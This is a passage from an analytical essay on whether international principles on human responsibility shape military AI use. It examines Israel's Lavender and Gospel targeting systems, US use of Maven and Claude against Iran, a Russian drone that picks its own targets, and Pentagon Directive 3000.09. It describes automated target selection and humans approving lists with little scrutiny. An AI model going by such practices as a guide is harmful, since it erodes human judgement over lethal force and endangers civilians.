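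### Whether existing law is enough

In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported from Geneva that states including Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they think existing laws suffice. Other governments want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

The United States argues that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. Commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon remain accountable for it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The word "care" is important because an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds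 may trust the software in good faith, and only a duty of care would make that trust a fault.

On this view, if careless officers go unpunished, the fault lies with the governments that decline to prosecute them. American military law partly supports this argument. It includes offences that do not require intent to kill, such as dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, and the Air Force has brought such charges after a mistaken strike. In April 2002 an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, mistook gunfire from Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar for an attack and bombed them, killing four. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter, but eventually found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. Even this modest penalty was more than anyone received for the Kabul strike. The victims in 2002 were soldiers of a close ally, whose government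 and public were demanding answers.

Critics reply that even willing prosecutors would need somebody to charge. Human Rights Watch argues that punishing an operator for a machine's unforeseeable actions would be unfair and legally difficult. States would then be unable to fulfil their duty to prosecute serious violations, and victims would have no remedy. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons.

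Human control is not sufficient, since people controlled the attacks in both Kunduz and Kabul, but it may still be necessary. The law on deployment gives the American side a partial answer to the critics. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that it would most likely be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose behaviour and effects the user cannot sufficiently foresee. Investigators could therefore ask why an officer released such a weapon over a town, instead of why it hit a particular house. An unlawful release makes the state responsible and could support a charge of dereliction. However, a reckless release is still not a war crime under the narrower reading of intent, so the gap the critics identify remains for the gravest charge.

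The ICC offers little help when a government will not act. It could have examined both Afghan strikes, because Afghanistan had joined the court in 2003 and the ICC can try foreigners for crimes committed there. But it takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to pursue it genuinely, and it would have faced the same problem of proving intent. In September 2021 its prosecutor, Karim Khan, citing limited resources, decided to concentrate on the Taliban and the Islamic State in Afghanistan and give lower priority to the rest of the investigation, including alleged crimes by Americans.

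States could narrow the legal gap without waiting for a new treaty by criminalizing the reckless use of weapons in their own law. They have time to consider this before the expert group reports back in 2028. The Lieber Institute article, by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, suggests minimum procedures for reviewing targets, software that can better explain its recommendations, and stricter control of high-risk functions. A minimum review procedure would particularly help military prosecutors, who could charge an officer with skipping a required check without having to prove what the officer believed about the target.

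## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The critics' fifth premise is that the principles have not affected military practice. Most of the evidence comes from recent wars. Israeli officers in Gaza and American officers in Iran used software to help choose what to bomb, and Russia has apparently begun launching drones that pick their own targets. Armies keep the details secret, so it matters whether a claim comes from a document, a named official or an anonymous source.

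### How the Israeli programs work

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, processes surveillance data and lists buildings and other structures to attack. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed, the lists include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military hits in the hope that the shock will turn people against Hamas.

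The Gospel, an Israeli military targeting program, almost certainly exists. The military described a tool of this kind on its website in 2020 and named the Gospel there in 2023. In November 2023 it also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets", according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database. Claims that people contribute little to the targeting have weaker support. The Conversation attributes the best-known description of the program, "a mass assassination factory", to a single former intelligence officer.

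Lavender is trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looks for the same characteristics in most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers set the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses positive unlabelled learning. The training data consist of some people whom the military already suspects and many others whose status nobody has established. The algorithm picks out those in the larger group who most resemble the suspects. One weakness is that the data include no confirmed civilians against which analysts could test the results. The characteristics used to identify suspects can also be innocent. In a book on military AI, Yossi Sariel, then commander of the intelligence unit 8200, suggested looking for people who share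 a chat group with a known militant or who often change phones or addresses, but civilians fleeing a bombardment might well change phones and addresses often too.

This technical account rests largely on documents, including Sariel's book and a February 2023 lecture. In the lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. It also confirmed that the military has a program that tracks phones and alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Officers reportedly call it "Where's Daddy?"

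### The figures published in 2024

The main source on how officers used Lavender's scores during the war is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation conducted with its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used such systems.

They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the person was a man. Two officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

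The figures imply the following:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly marked | 10% of 37,000 | 3,700 |
| Time spent approving the whole list | 37,000 × 20 seconds | About 206 hours |
| Time needed at one hour per name | 37,000 × 1 hour | 37,000 hours |

Ten officers could have approved the whole list in less than 21 hours each. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 100 analysts about a month of 12-hour days, which is a lot of work in a war but seems feasible for a large army. One officer told +972 Magazine that junior militants were not worth the time.

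These results are rough. Lavender's 37,000 names were potential targets, and the officers did not claim that the army had approved or bombed all of them. The total also rose and fell as officers moved the threshold. The 206 hours cover only the approval of names, since B. said that the expected harm to civilians was examined afterwards.

The error rate is uncertain too. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people on a list of that length. The 10 per cent figure may also be too low. B. said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which presumably led to more mistakes. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the team had included civil defence workers among its examples of Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample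 used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

More time would not have helped much if officers had kept making the same check. Listening to a recording for a man's voice would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. According to B., a common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to his son or brother.

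### The military's denials

The Israeli military rejected much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its contents were not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders had to assess the expected civilian harm for each one. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended the software.

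The military told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to accept because its own data science chief had described doing almost exactly that a year earlier. The military's claim about independent checks is harder to assess, because a directive may well have required them and officers may have ignored it or received other orders.

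In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott reconciles the two accounts by arguing that the military described how its process was supposed to work, while the anonymous officers described what happened after the attack of 7 October. Both sides agree that a human formally approved each target, and the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

Elliott also cites the air force's announcement that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, and doubts that so few could review the targets carefully. On those numbers, each lawyer would have had almost 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but 50 times as long as B. spent on a name. The first 100 hours also came well before the army reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists,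 so the strike count is poor evidence of how officers used Lavender.

In a reply posted under the article, Cox, a former military lawyer who had reviewed thousands of targets, said this mischaracterised targeting. Cox considered it good practice for a lawyer to review every file when there is time, but not a legal requirement. Cox also warned against trusting unnamed sources and thought Israel might have used the technology to reduce harm to civilians.

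The concern about sources is fair. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the six officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concluded that nobody could fully do so without access to the systems. The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, about when others said the army began adopting Lavender's lists wholesale.

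There are also reasons to believe the officers. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who led the investigation, explains in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources are whistleblowers and others talk openly because they think everything the army has done is justified. B. seems closer to the second kind on this point, since he told +972 Magazine that the statistical approach had "proven itself" and that he trusted it more than he trusted a grieving soldier. If he approved of the shortcut, he had less reason to exaggerate it.

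### Later evidence from Gaza

Human Rights Watch found that other Israeli software relied on poor data. In May 2024 the organization discovered that the military had posted source code online, apparently by accident, with data on the 620 blocks into which it had divided Gaza. The population figures matched a census taken ten years earlier. The data resembled journalists' descriptions of a system for tracking evacuations, which officers used to decide where they could attack and with what weapons. An officer relying on that system might think an occupied building was empty, and even careful approval of the target's name would not reveal the mistake.

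The Lieber Institute describes a related problem with facial recognition. Whistleblowers said biometric systems at checkpoints had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas members and that soldiers had wrongly arrested and interrogated them. This account also rests on anonymous testimony.

The most widely quoted later finding, in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, draws on a classified intelligence database whose existence the army confirmed. The Irish Examiner's *Revealed* reports that by May 2025 the database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when the total death toll had reached 53,000. Named fighters therefore made up 17 per cent of the dead, and the 83 per cent figure counts everyone else as a civilian. If Israel had also killed 5,000 fighters whom its analysts could not name, the civilian share would be about 74 per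 cent.

This figure does not show how carefully people reviewed Lavender's output. If every strike killed one militant and the maximum of 15 civilians that officers said the rules allowed, about 94 per cent of the dead would be civilians even with no mistakes in the target list. The number of civilian deaths an army is willing to accept, which commanders set, may matter more than the quality of its software.

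### Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have without it. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity.

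Maven incorporates Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The main account of their combined use is a Washington Post article, on which The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) is based. An extract on OODA Loop shows that the Post based its description of Maven's role in targeting on three unnamed people familiar with the system. According to The Decoder's summary of the reporting, the software suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The *Guardian* added that Palantir's system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal.

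The reports attribute hundreds of target suggestions to the combined system, and planners may have had many other targets on file for years. The reports do not support the implication in some coverage that Claude chose the thousand targets. Defense One (2026) also cautioned against treating Claude as the decisive part, because it is one component of the larger platform.

The main on-the-record statement about human review came from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His assurance about human decisions rules out software firing without human approval, but it still allows an officer to approve whatever the software ranks first.

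The speed of the campaign does not establish whether officers had time to consider each target. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but 84 officers working 12-hour shifts could have given each target an hour, and a headquarters planning a war could probably assign that many. The pace later averaged about 300 targets a day, and planners could have reviewed many of the targets before the war started. Whether officers had an hour for each target, or used it, would depend on staffing and orders that the Pentagon has not published.

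The worst known strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Defense One reports that an American Tomahawk missile killed 175 people there, and that the deaths added to questions about AI. In March the *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that American forces were responsible and had used outdated data about a building that once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base.

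If that is right, the mistake resembles the accidental bombing of the Kunduz hospital more than a failure peculiar to AI. An outdated database entry can mislead a human analyst as easily as a program. Software might still have made the outdated entry more dangerous, because a target presented with coordinates, a ranking and a recommended weapon looks as though someone has already checked it. To find out, investigators would need to establish whether Maven had proposed the school, what the approving officer saw, and whether a recent satellite image was available.

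### Ukraine and Russia

Jamming has given both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to automate their drones. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and the enemy tries to jam the radio link before the drone arrives. With machine vision, the operator can select a vehicle on the screen and the drone will keep following it after the link is lost. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that until now armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for this last stage of an attack.

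A human still chooses the particular target in these attacks, but the operator can no longer change course in the last few seconds, for instance if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. An artillery officer likewise cannot redirect a shell already in the air. Most readings of the human responsibility principles allow this, though one that requires someone to be able to call off the attack until the end would not.

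On 6 July 2026 Russia attacked a filling station in Zaporizhzhia with drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that an operator had programmed the AI-controlled drone to fly to the filling station and find a target there by itself. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

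The evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the attack appears. Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them. The drones flew in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. Inside them, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars and held unencrypted computer code and images of the terrain.

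The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering the drone. The terrain images may have been used only for navigation, since cruise missiles have for decades compared the ground below with stored maps without choosing their targets. Only the code indicates that the drone could select a target, because the experts said it showed what sorts of objects the drone had learned to attack. The *Times* journalists photographed the modules in two other drones, but Meduza notes that their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

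Outside experts largely accepted the account. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reported a warning from Serhii Minaiev, a Ukrainian air defence commander in Zaporizhzhia, that the world would be living in a "Terminator" film within a few years.

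A pilot probably would not have saved the three victims. The drone hit a wall on its way to a target that a person had chosen, and a piloted drone that reached the propane tanks might have killed more people. The decision to attack a filling station in a city seems to have mattered more than the lack of a pilot at the end of the flight. But a pilot could have seen people nearby and turned the drone away, which nobody was able to do here.

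Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were testing similar technology in occupied Crimea, using systems that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from attacks by these systems.

### Which texts the states had endorsed

All four of these armies belong to parties to the CCW, which endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2019. Their other commitments differ.

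Israel attended the first REAIM summit in February 2023 but did not sign the Call to Action. When its war in Gaza began that October, the Political Declaration was not yet effectively an agreement between states, because the United States did not announce the first group of endorsing countries until 1 November. The Guiding Principles were therefore the only one of these international texts that Israel had accepted during the weeks the anonymous officers described.

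By the time it attacked Iran, the United States had accepted nearly all the texts discussed here. It had written the Political Declaration and supported the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, though it declined to sign the A Coruña text about three weeks before the attack. Russia had endorsed only the Guiding Principles. Ukraine had endorsed them too and had signed the A Coruña text.

### Three readings of the same practice

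If an army uses AI to choose targets after its government has promised that humans will remain responsible, it may have broken that principle, or it may have kept it because a human formally approved the strike. The principle may also not have applied. Critics often infer from the continued use of such targeting that the principles failed, without first establishing which of these is true.

The easiest question to answer is whether a principle applied, since public documents mostly show whether the state had endorsed a text by that date and whether the text covers that kind of system. Establishing whether an army followed the principle is harder, because it takes evidence from inside the command post and a decision about what the principle requires.

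The rate at which officers reject targets would be especially useful. If software is wrong about one name in ten, officers who carefully check 1,000 names should reject about 100. If they reject three, they are probably adding little. The comparison needs an independent estimate of the error rate, because officers would also reject very few names if the software were nearly perfect. An army could test its officers by slipping 50 known civilians into a practice list and counting how many the officers approve.

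| Evidence | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The state had not endorsed any text covering this kind of system | The principle did not apply |
| Officers had time, saw the underlying intelligence, and caught most known errors | The army kept the principle, even on a demanding reading |
| A named officer approved each strike but caught almost no errors | The army kept it on the loosest reading and broke it on a demanding one |
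| Orders told officers to accept the software's choices, or punished them for refusing | The same, with more of the blame on senior commanders |
| Nobody can say who authorised the attack | The army broke the principle on any reading |

In Gaza, the evidence best supports the reading that the principles did not apply. Israel had endorsed only a text on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for years to ban such weapons, says that the Gospel and Lavender are not among them because a human makes each decision to attack. This is another example of the gap in scope over decision-support systems. However, principle (b) refers broadly to "decisions on the use of weapons systems", which might include a decision to bomb a house because of a score. On that view, the army followed the principle in the loosest sense, because a named officer could answer for each approval.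 But if the officers' accounts are true, it broke the principle in any sense that requires judgement, since B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

Iran is a better test because the United States had endorsed texts that clearly cover such software. Cooper's statement is consistent with American forces having kept the principle, and nothing in the public record shows that they broke it. The evidence is thin, though. A named official described the rule and anonymous sources described the software, but nobody has described in detail what officers did between receiving a recommendation and approving it. If they relied on the software's assessment of whether a strike was legal, which the *Guardian* report suggests is possible, they fell short of the ICRC's standard that only people may make that assessment. The deaths in Minab do not settle whether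 American forces kept the principle, because even a careful officer can make a terrible mistake.

The Guiding Principles applied most clearly to the Russian drone, but they do not prohibit a weapon that selects its own target. Someone chose the filling station and launched the drone, so Russia could argue that a human remained responsible. That argument would be more convincing if a Russian commander had to answer for the three deaths, because principle (d) calls for both a chain of command and accountability within it. The attack broke principle (b) if that principle is read strictly, as requiring a person to choose each target.

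None of the three cases is a clear breach on every reading. They therefore support the critics' fifth premise less than the critics might expect, and the first two premises more. Better compliance would not have solved the problems these cases show. If a state can let an officer spend 20 seconds on a name, or let a drone search for propane tanks, and still plausibly say that it kept its commitment, the problem is what the principle requires. In the Israeli case, the problem is what the principle covers and who accepted it.

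### Whether practice would have been worse

Defenders can reply that armies might have behaved worse without the principles. Israel might have connected Lavender directly to its bombers, or American commanders might have let Maven approve targets at night. If the principles prevented only the worst conduct, the record would still look the way critics describe it.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Officials in both countries insist that people make the final decision, even when boasting about speed. The Israeli data science chief said in 2023 that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", and Cooper made the same point three years later. Governments seem to think that saying otherwise would harm them. But IHL alone could explain why officials say this, as could a commander's ordinary wish to stay in command.

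Officers in +972 Magazine's investigation said the mass targeting of junior militants stopped because of American pressure, the need to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah, and the fact that most of the homes were already gone. None of them mentioned an international principle. In Ukraine, armies left the choice of target to operators for years, at least as likely because the technology was not ready as out of restraint. Russia began testing autonomous targeting during the war, using a computer that anyone can buy from a reseller.

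Comparing states that endorsed the principles with states that did not is a poor way to tell whether the principles affect conduct. Israel struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign, or 40 an hour. The United States, which had endorsed far more principles, struck about 42 targets an hour in Iran. These similar rates do not show that the extra endorsements made no difference, because the rate of strikes does not measure how carefully people reviewed them. The circumstances also differed, since the United States could choose when to start and Israel was reacting to a massacre. Without the principles, the American rate might have been higher or the review more superficial.

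The comparison would be unreliable even with many more countries, because governments may promise only what they already intended to do, a problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about treaties. Comparing the same army before and after it endorsed a text would avoid that problem but create another, because AI improved so quickly over the same years that what commanders could do with it changed along with their commitments.

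Internal records would be more informative. If a legal adviser had blocked a feature that approved targets automatically and cited the Political Declaration as the reason, that would be good evidence that the Declaration had affected at least one decision. Defenders would have to find such decisions, but armies rarely publish proposals they reject.

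## Whether the principles change military doctrine

Defenders of the human responsibility principles first answer the critics by pointing to the rules that some armies publish for approving weapons. They argue that a defence ministry turns a principle into orders, tests and training, which soldiers must follow with or without a treaty.

Three of the best-known defenders worked on these policies. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy when the department revised the directive in 2023. Shawn Steene helped develop the Political Declaration and defended it with Chris Jenks in an article for the Lieber Institute. They know how the rules work better than most critics do, but their involvement also gives them reasons to judge the rules favorably.

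### From principle to procedure

If a contractor wanted to sell the US Army a drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers and attacks them without human approval, its engineers could learn almost nothing from the principle that humans remain responsible, but could learn more from the directive.

The drone's managers first have to find out whether it needs a special review. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense said that under the 2012 version of the directive, officials did not always know whom to ask or how to start the process. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Horowitz described the group as "essentially a clearing house" for developers with such questions. If the drone counts as autonomous and no exemption applies, it needs both of the directive's senior approvals.

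Between the two approvals, the Department of Defense requires checks of the hardware and software, followed by trials under realistic conditions. These tests must show that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop and ask an operator. If the drone drifts out of the valley during a trial, the engineers have to fix it. The army must also write doctrine and tactics for this particular weapon and train people to use it. According to the Department of Defense summary, anyone who later authorises an attack must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

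Once implemented, the principle is a boundary in the drone's software and some pages in a manual. The officer who launches the drone does not need to have heard of the Guiding Principles. An officer who skips a required procedure can be disciplined for disobeying orders. The critics' fourth premise, that nobody penalises a breach, is therefore too strong once a principle has become an order. However, the officer's own service decides whether to punish anyone.

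Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) compares the 2012 policy to a traffic light. Familiar kinds of weapon had a green light, while anything new had a yellow light and went to senior officials for review. The policy's value depends on what those officials do, and the public knows very little about that. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons the reviewers have rejected, delayed or changed. A published refusal would be better evidence for the defenders' case than another description of the process.

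The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and mines, among other things, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a copy in a database of AI policies. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Congress wants to know when the review is waived, and legislated on the matter in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

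### What the international texts added

Even if the directive works well, the international principles may have contributed little to that. The Department of Defense issued its first version seven years before the CCW parties endorsed the Guiding Principles and more than ten years before the Political Declaration.

The influence seems to have run mostly from American policy to the international texts. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's paragraph on unintended bias to an ethical principle that the Pentagon had already adopted for itself, and they cite the directive's senior reviews as an example of the oversight that another paragraph recommends. The United States could therefore comply with much of the Declaration without changing its practices.

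The 2023 revision is a better example of principles changing a directive, although these principles were domestic. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a short list of ethical principles for AI, which at first were about as general as the international ones. Three years later the department required weapons that use AI to be consistent with them. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz told reporters that the department revised the directive partly to include them.

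The revision was also due under Pentagon rules, which require the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz said the timing was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy". The department played down the changes, though Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, described the new version as the first major update since 2012. Human Rights Watch accepted that the department was serious about having a process, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

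Other defence ministries have adopted similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, quotes NATO's principles of October 2021, under which members are to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Pentagon had used the same phrase in 2020. Wording can evidently spread between allies without a treaty, but this phrase probably came from US policy rather than the Guiding Principles.

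Britain's case is less clear. Its defence ministry issued JSP 936, a detailed set of rules on military AI, in November 2024, after endorsing both the REAIM Call to Action and the Political Declaration. The Cove summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". But the ministry had already committed to human control in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, so the 2024 rules might have been much the same without either international text.

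The Declaration is more likely to have mattered in countries that had no policy on military AI when they endorsed it. When Steene and Jenks wrote about it in November 2023, regular meetings for states to share what they had learned were still only planned. The first took place near Washington in March 2024, where delegates from 60 countries chose five of those countries to lead a year of work on putting the guidelines into practice.

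A small defence ministry could save much work by copying a review procedure that another country shared at such a meeting. Good evidence of influence would be a state that had no similar procedure, adopted one after endorsing the Declaration, and gave the Declaration as its reason. Endorsers promised to publish information about what they had done, and a ministry with a success to report would have little reason to hide it. But the defenders' best-documented examples are still the United States and its close allies, where the principles mostly restated what officials already believed.

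### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States is also the hardest test of the reply, because in 2026 the government in charge of the world's most developed policy wanted to adopt military AI much faster.

On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy under which AI suppliers must let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The human judgement clause in Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so a use could break the directive and still be lawful. A supplier that accepted Hegseth's terms would have no grounds to object if the department later dropped the clause.

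Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to remove either limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department would not let a supplier set the terms, and it rejected the limits on 27 February.

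The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and turned to other companies. The dispute went to court. Meanwhile, American forces were using Claude as part of Maven in the war on Iran, which had begun the day after the rejection.

Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, explains in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the dispute involved two questions: who controls a system once the military has it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument on the first question. Few governments would want a company to be able to disable a weapon during a war, and voters cannot remove a company's executives.

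Critics of the principles can still find support in the episode. The Pentagon was willing to say that it wanted humans involved, but not to accept a clause that someone else could enforce. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's limit was also stricter than the Pentagon's own directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The contract ruled out using Claude in any fully autonomous weapon. The department may therefore have objected to what the limit prohibited as well as to who would enforce it.

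### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had until about 3 September to finish the update and must review the directive every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle tied to changes in technology.

Under the White House memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable", but that passage concerns their obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not mention human judgement over the use of force. Elsewhere the memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Corrective action could mean stopping a drone before it strikes or withdrawing the model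 after a week of poor results.

Although Horowitz had served in the previous administration, he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He welcomed its emphasis on a human chain of command, which experts from both parties had recommended for years. He also thought it sensible to update the directive because the technology was moving so fast, and suggested that a new version could be easier for the public to understand. His main worry was whether the people enforcing the rules would respect checks on their power. This is a large concession, because the argument that the principles change doctrine depends on leaders wanting the procedures to work.

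Others worried about the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents, and that allies might then withdraw access to their bases or airspace.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In late July, Just Security still described the update as forthcoming, and later news coverage of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons has not reported its release. The department could have issued the new directive without publishing it. If it has not issued one, the 2023 version is still in force, including the clause on appropriate levels of human judgement. It is not publicly known whether the next version will keep that clause.

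Officials have also given confusing accounts of the directive's current version. In June a defence official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025) had complained a year earlier, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that officials and commentators kept saying that it did.

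The official may only have wanted to reassure the public. But if many officers share the mistake, it may lead them to act more cautiously than the directive requires.

### What the reversal shows

The human judgement clause lasted for years because no government much wanted to remove it. It survived Trump's first term, when the Pentagon made only small changes to the directive. Its survival is weaker evidence than it seems that the clause constrains governments, since a rule does so only when a government would prefer to act differently.

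A less sympathetic government later needed only a single paragraph to order a rewrite of the directive. A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but the Pentagon does not need permission and does not have to consult the other states that endorsed the Political Declaration. The Pentagon's offices for reducing civilian harm were closed in a similar way.

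A government can also weaken the procedures without changing the text. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. The requirement for realistic testing could remain unchanged while fewer people were available to do the testing.

Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the human judgement clause and the review process into law. According to Liang, the draft also specifies some of what the clause leaves open. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The same committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to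 take full advantage of them.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it goes further by having the department extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension could cover some of the software that proposes targets, whose omission is the largest gap in the directive's scope.

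Neither version was law by late October. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such limits in the final act, and Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that lawmakers were considering them. Congress is also enthusiastic about the technology. LawAI, a legal research institute, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's act, many meant to speed up adoption.

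Meanwhile the Pentagon has been building an organisation to use the weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page plan for the command, dated 30 November, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The plan sets deadlines of 7 January for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the plan notes that without legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

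The planners describe the command's mission as building affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange". They do not mention human judgement. A mission statement would not necessarily include it, and the directive would still apply to the command's weapons. But the command will train people, write doctrine and create careers in robotics. Defenders are right that orders can carry a principle down to the officer in the field, but that officer can also learn from orders that speed matters most. An officer whose promotion depends on fielding drones quickly may come to see a long review as an obstacle.

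### Norms that come from use

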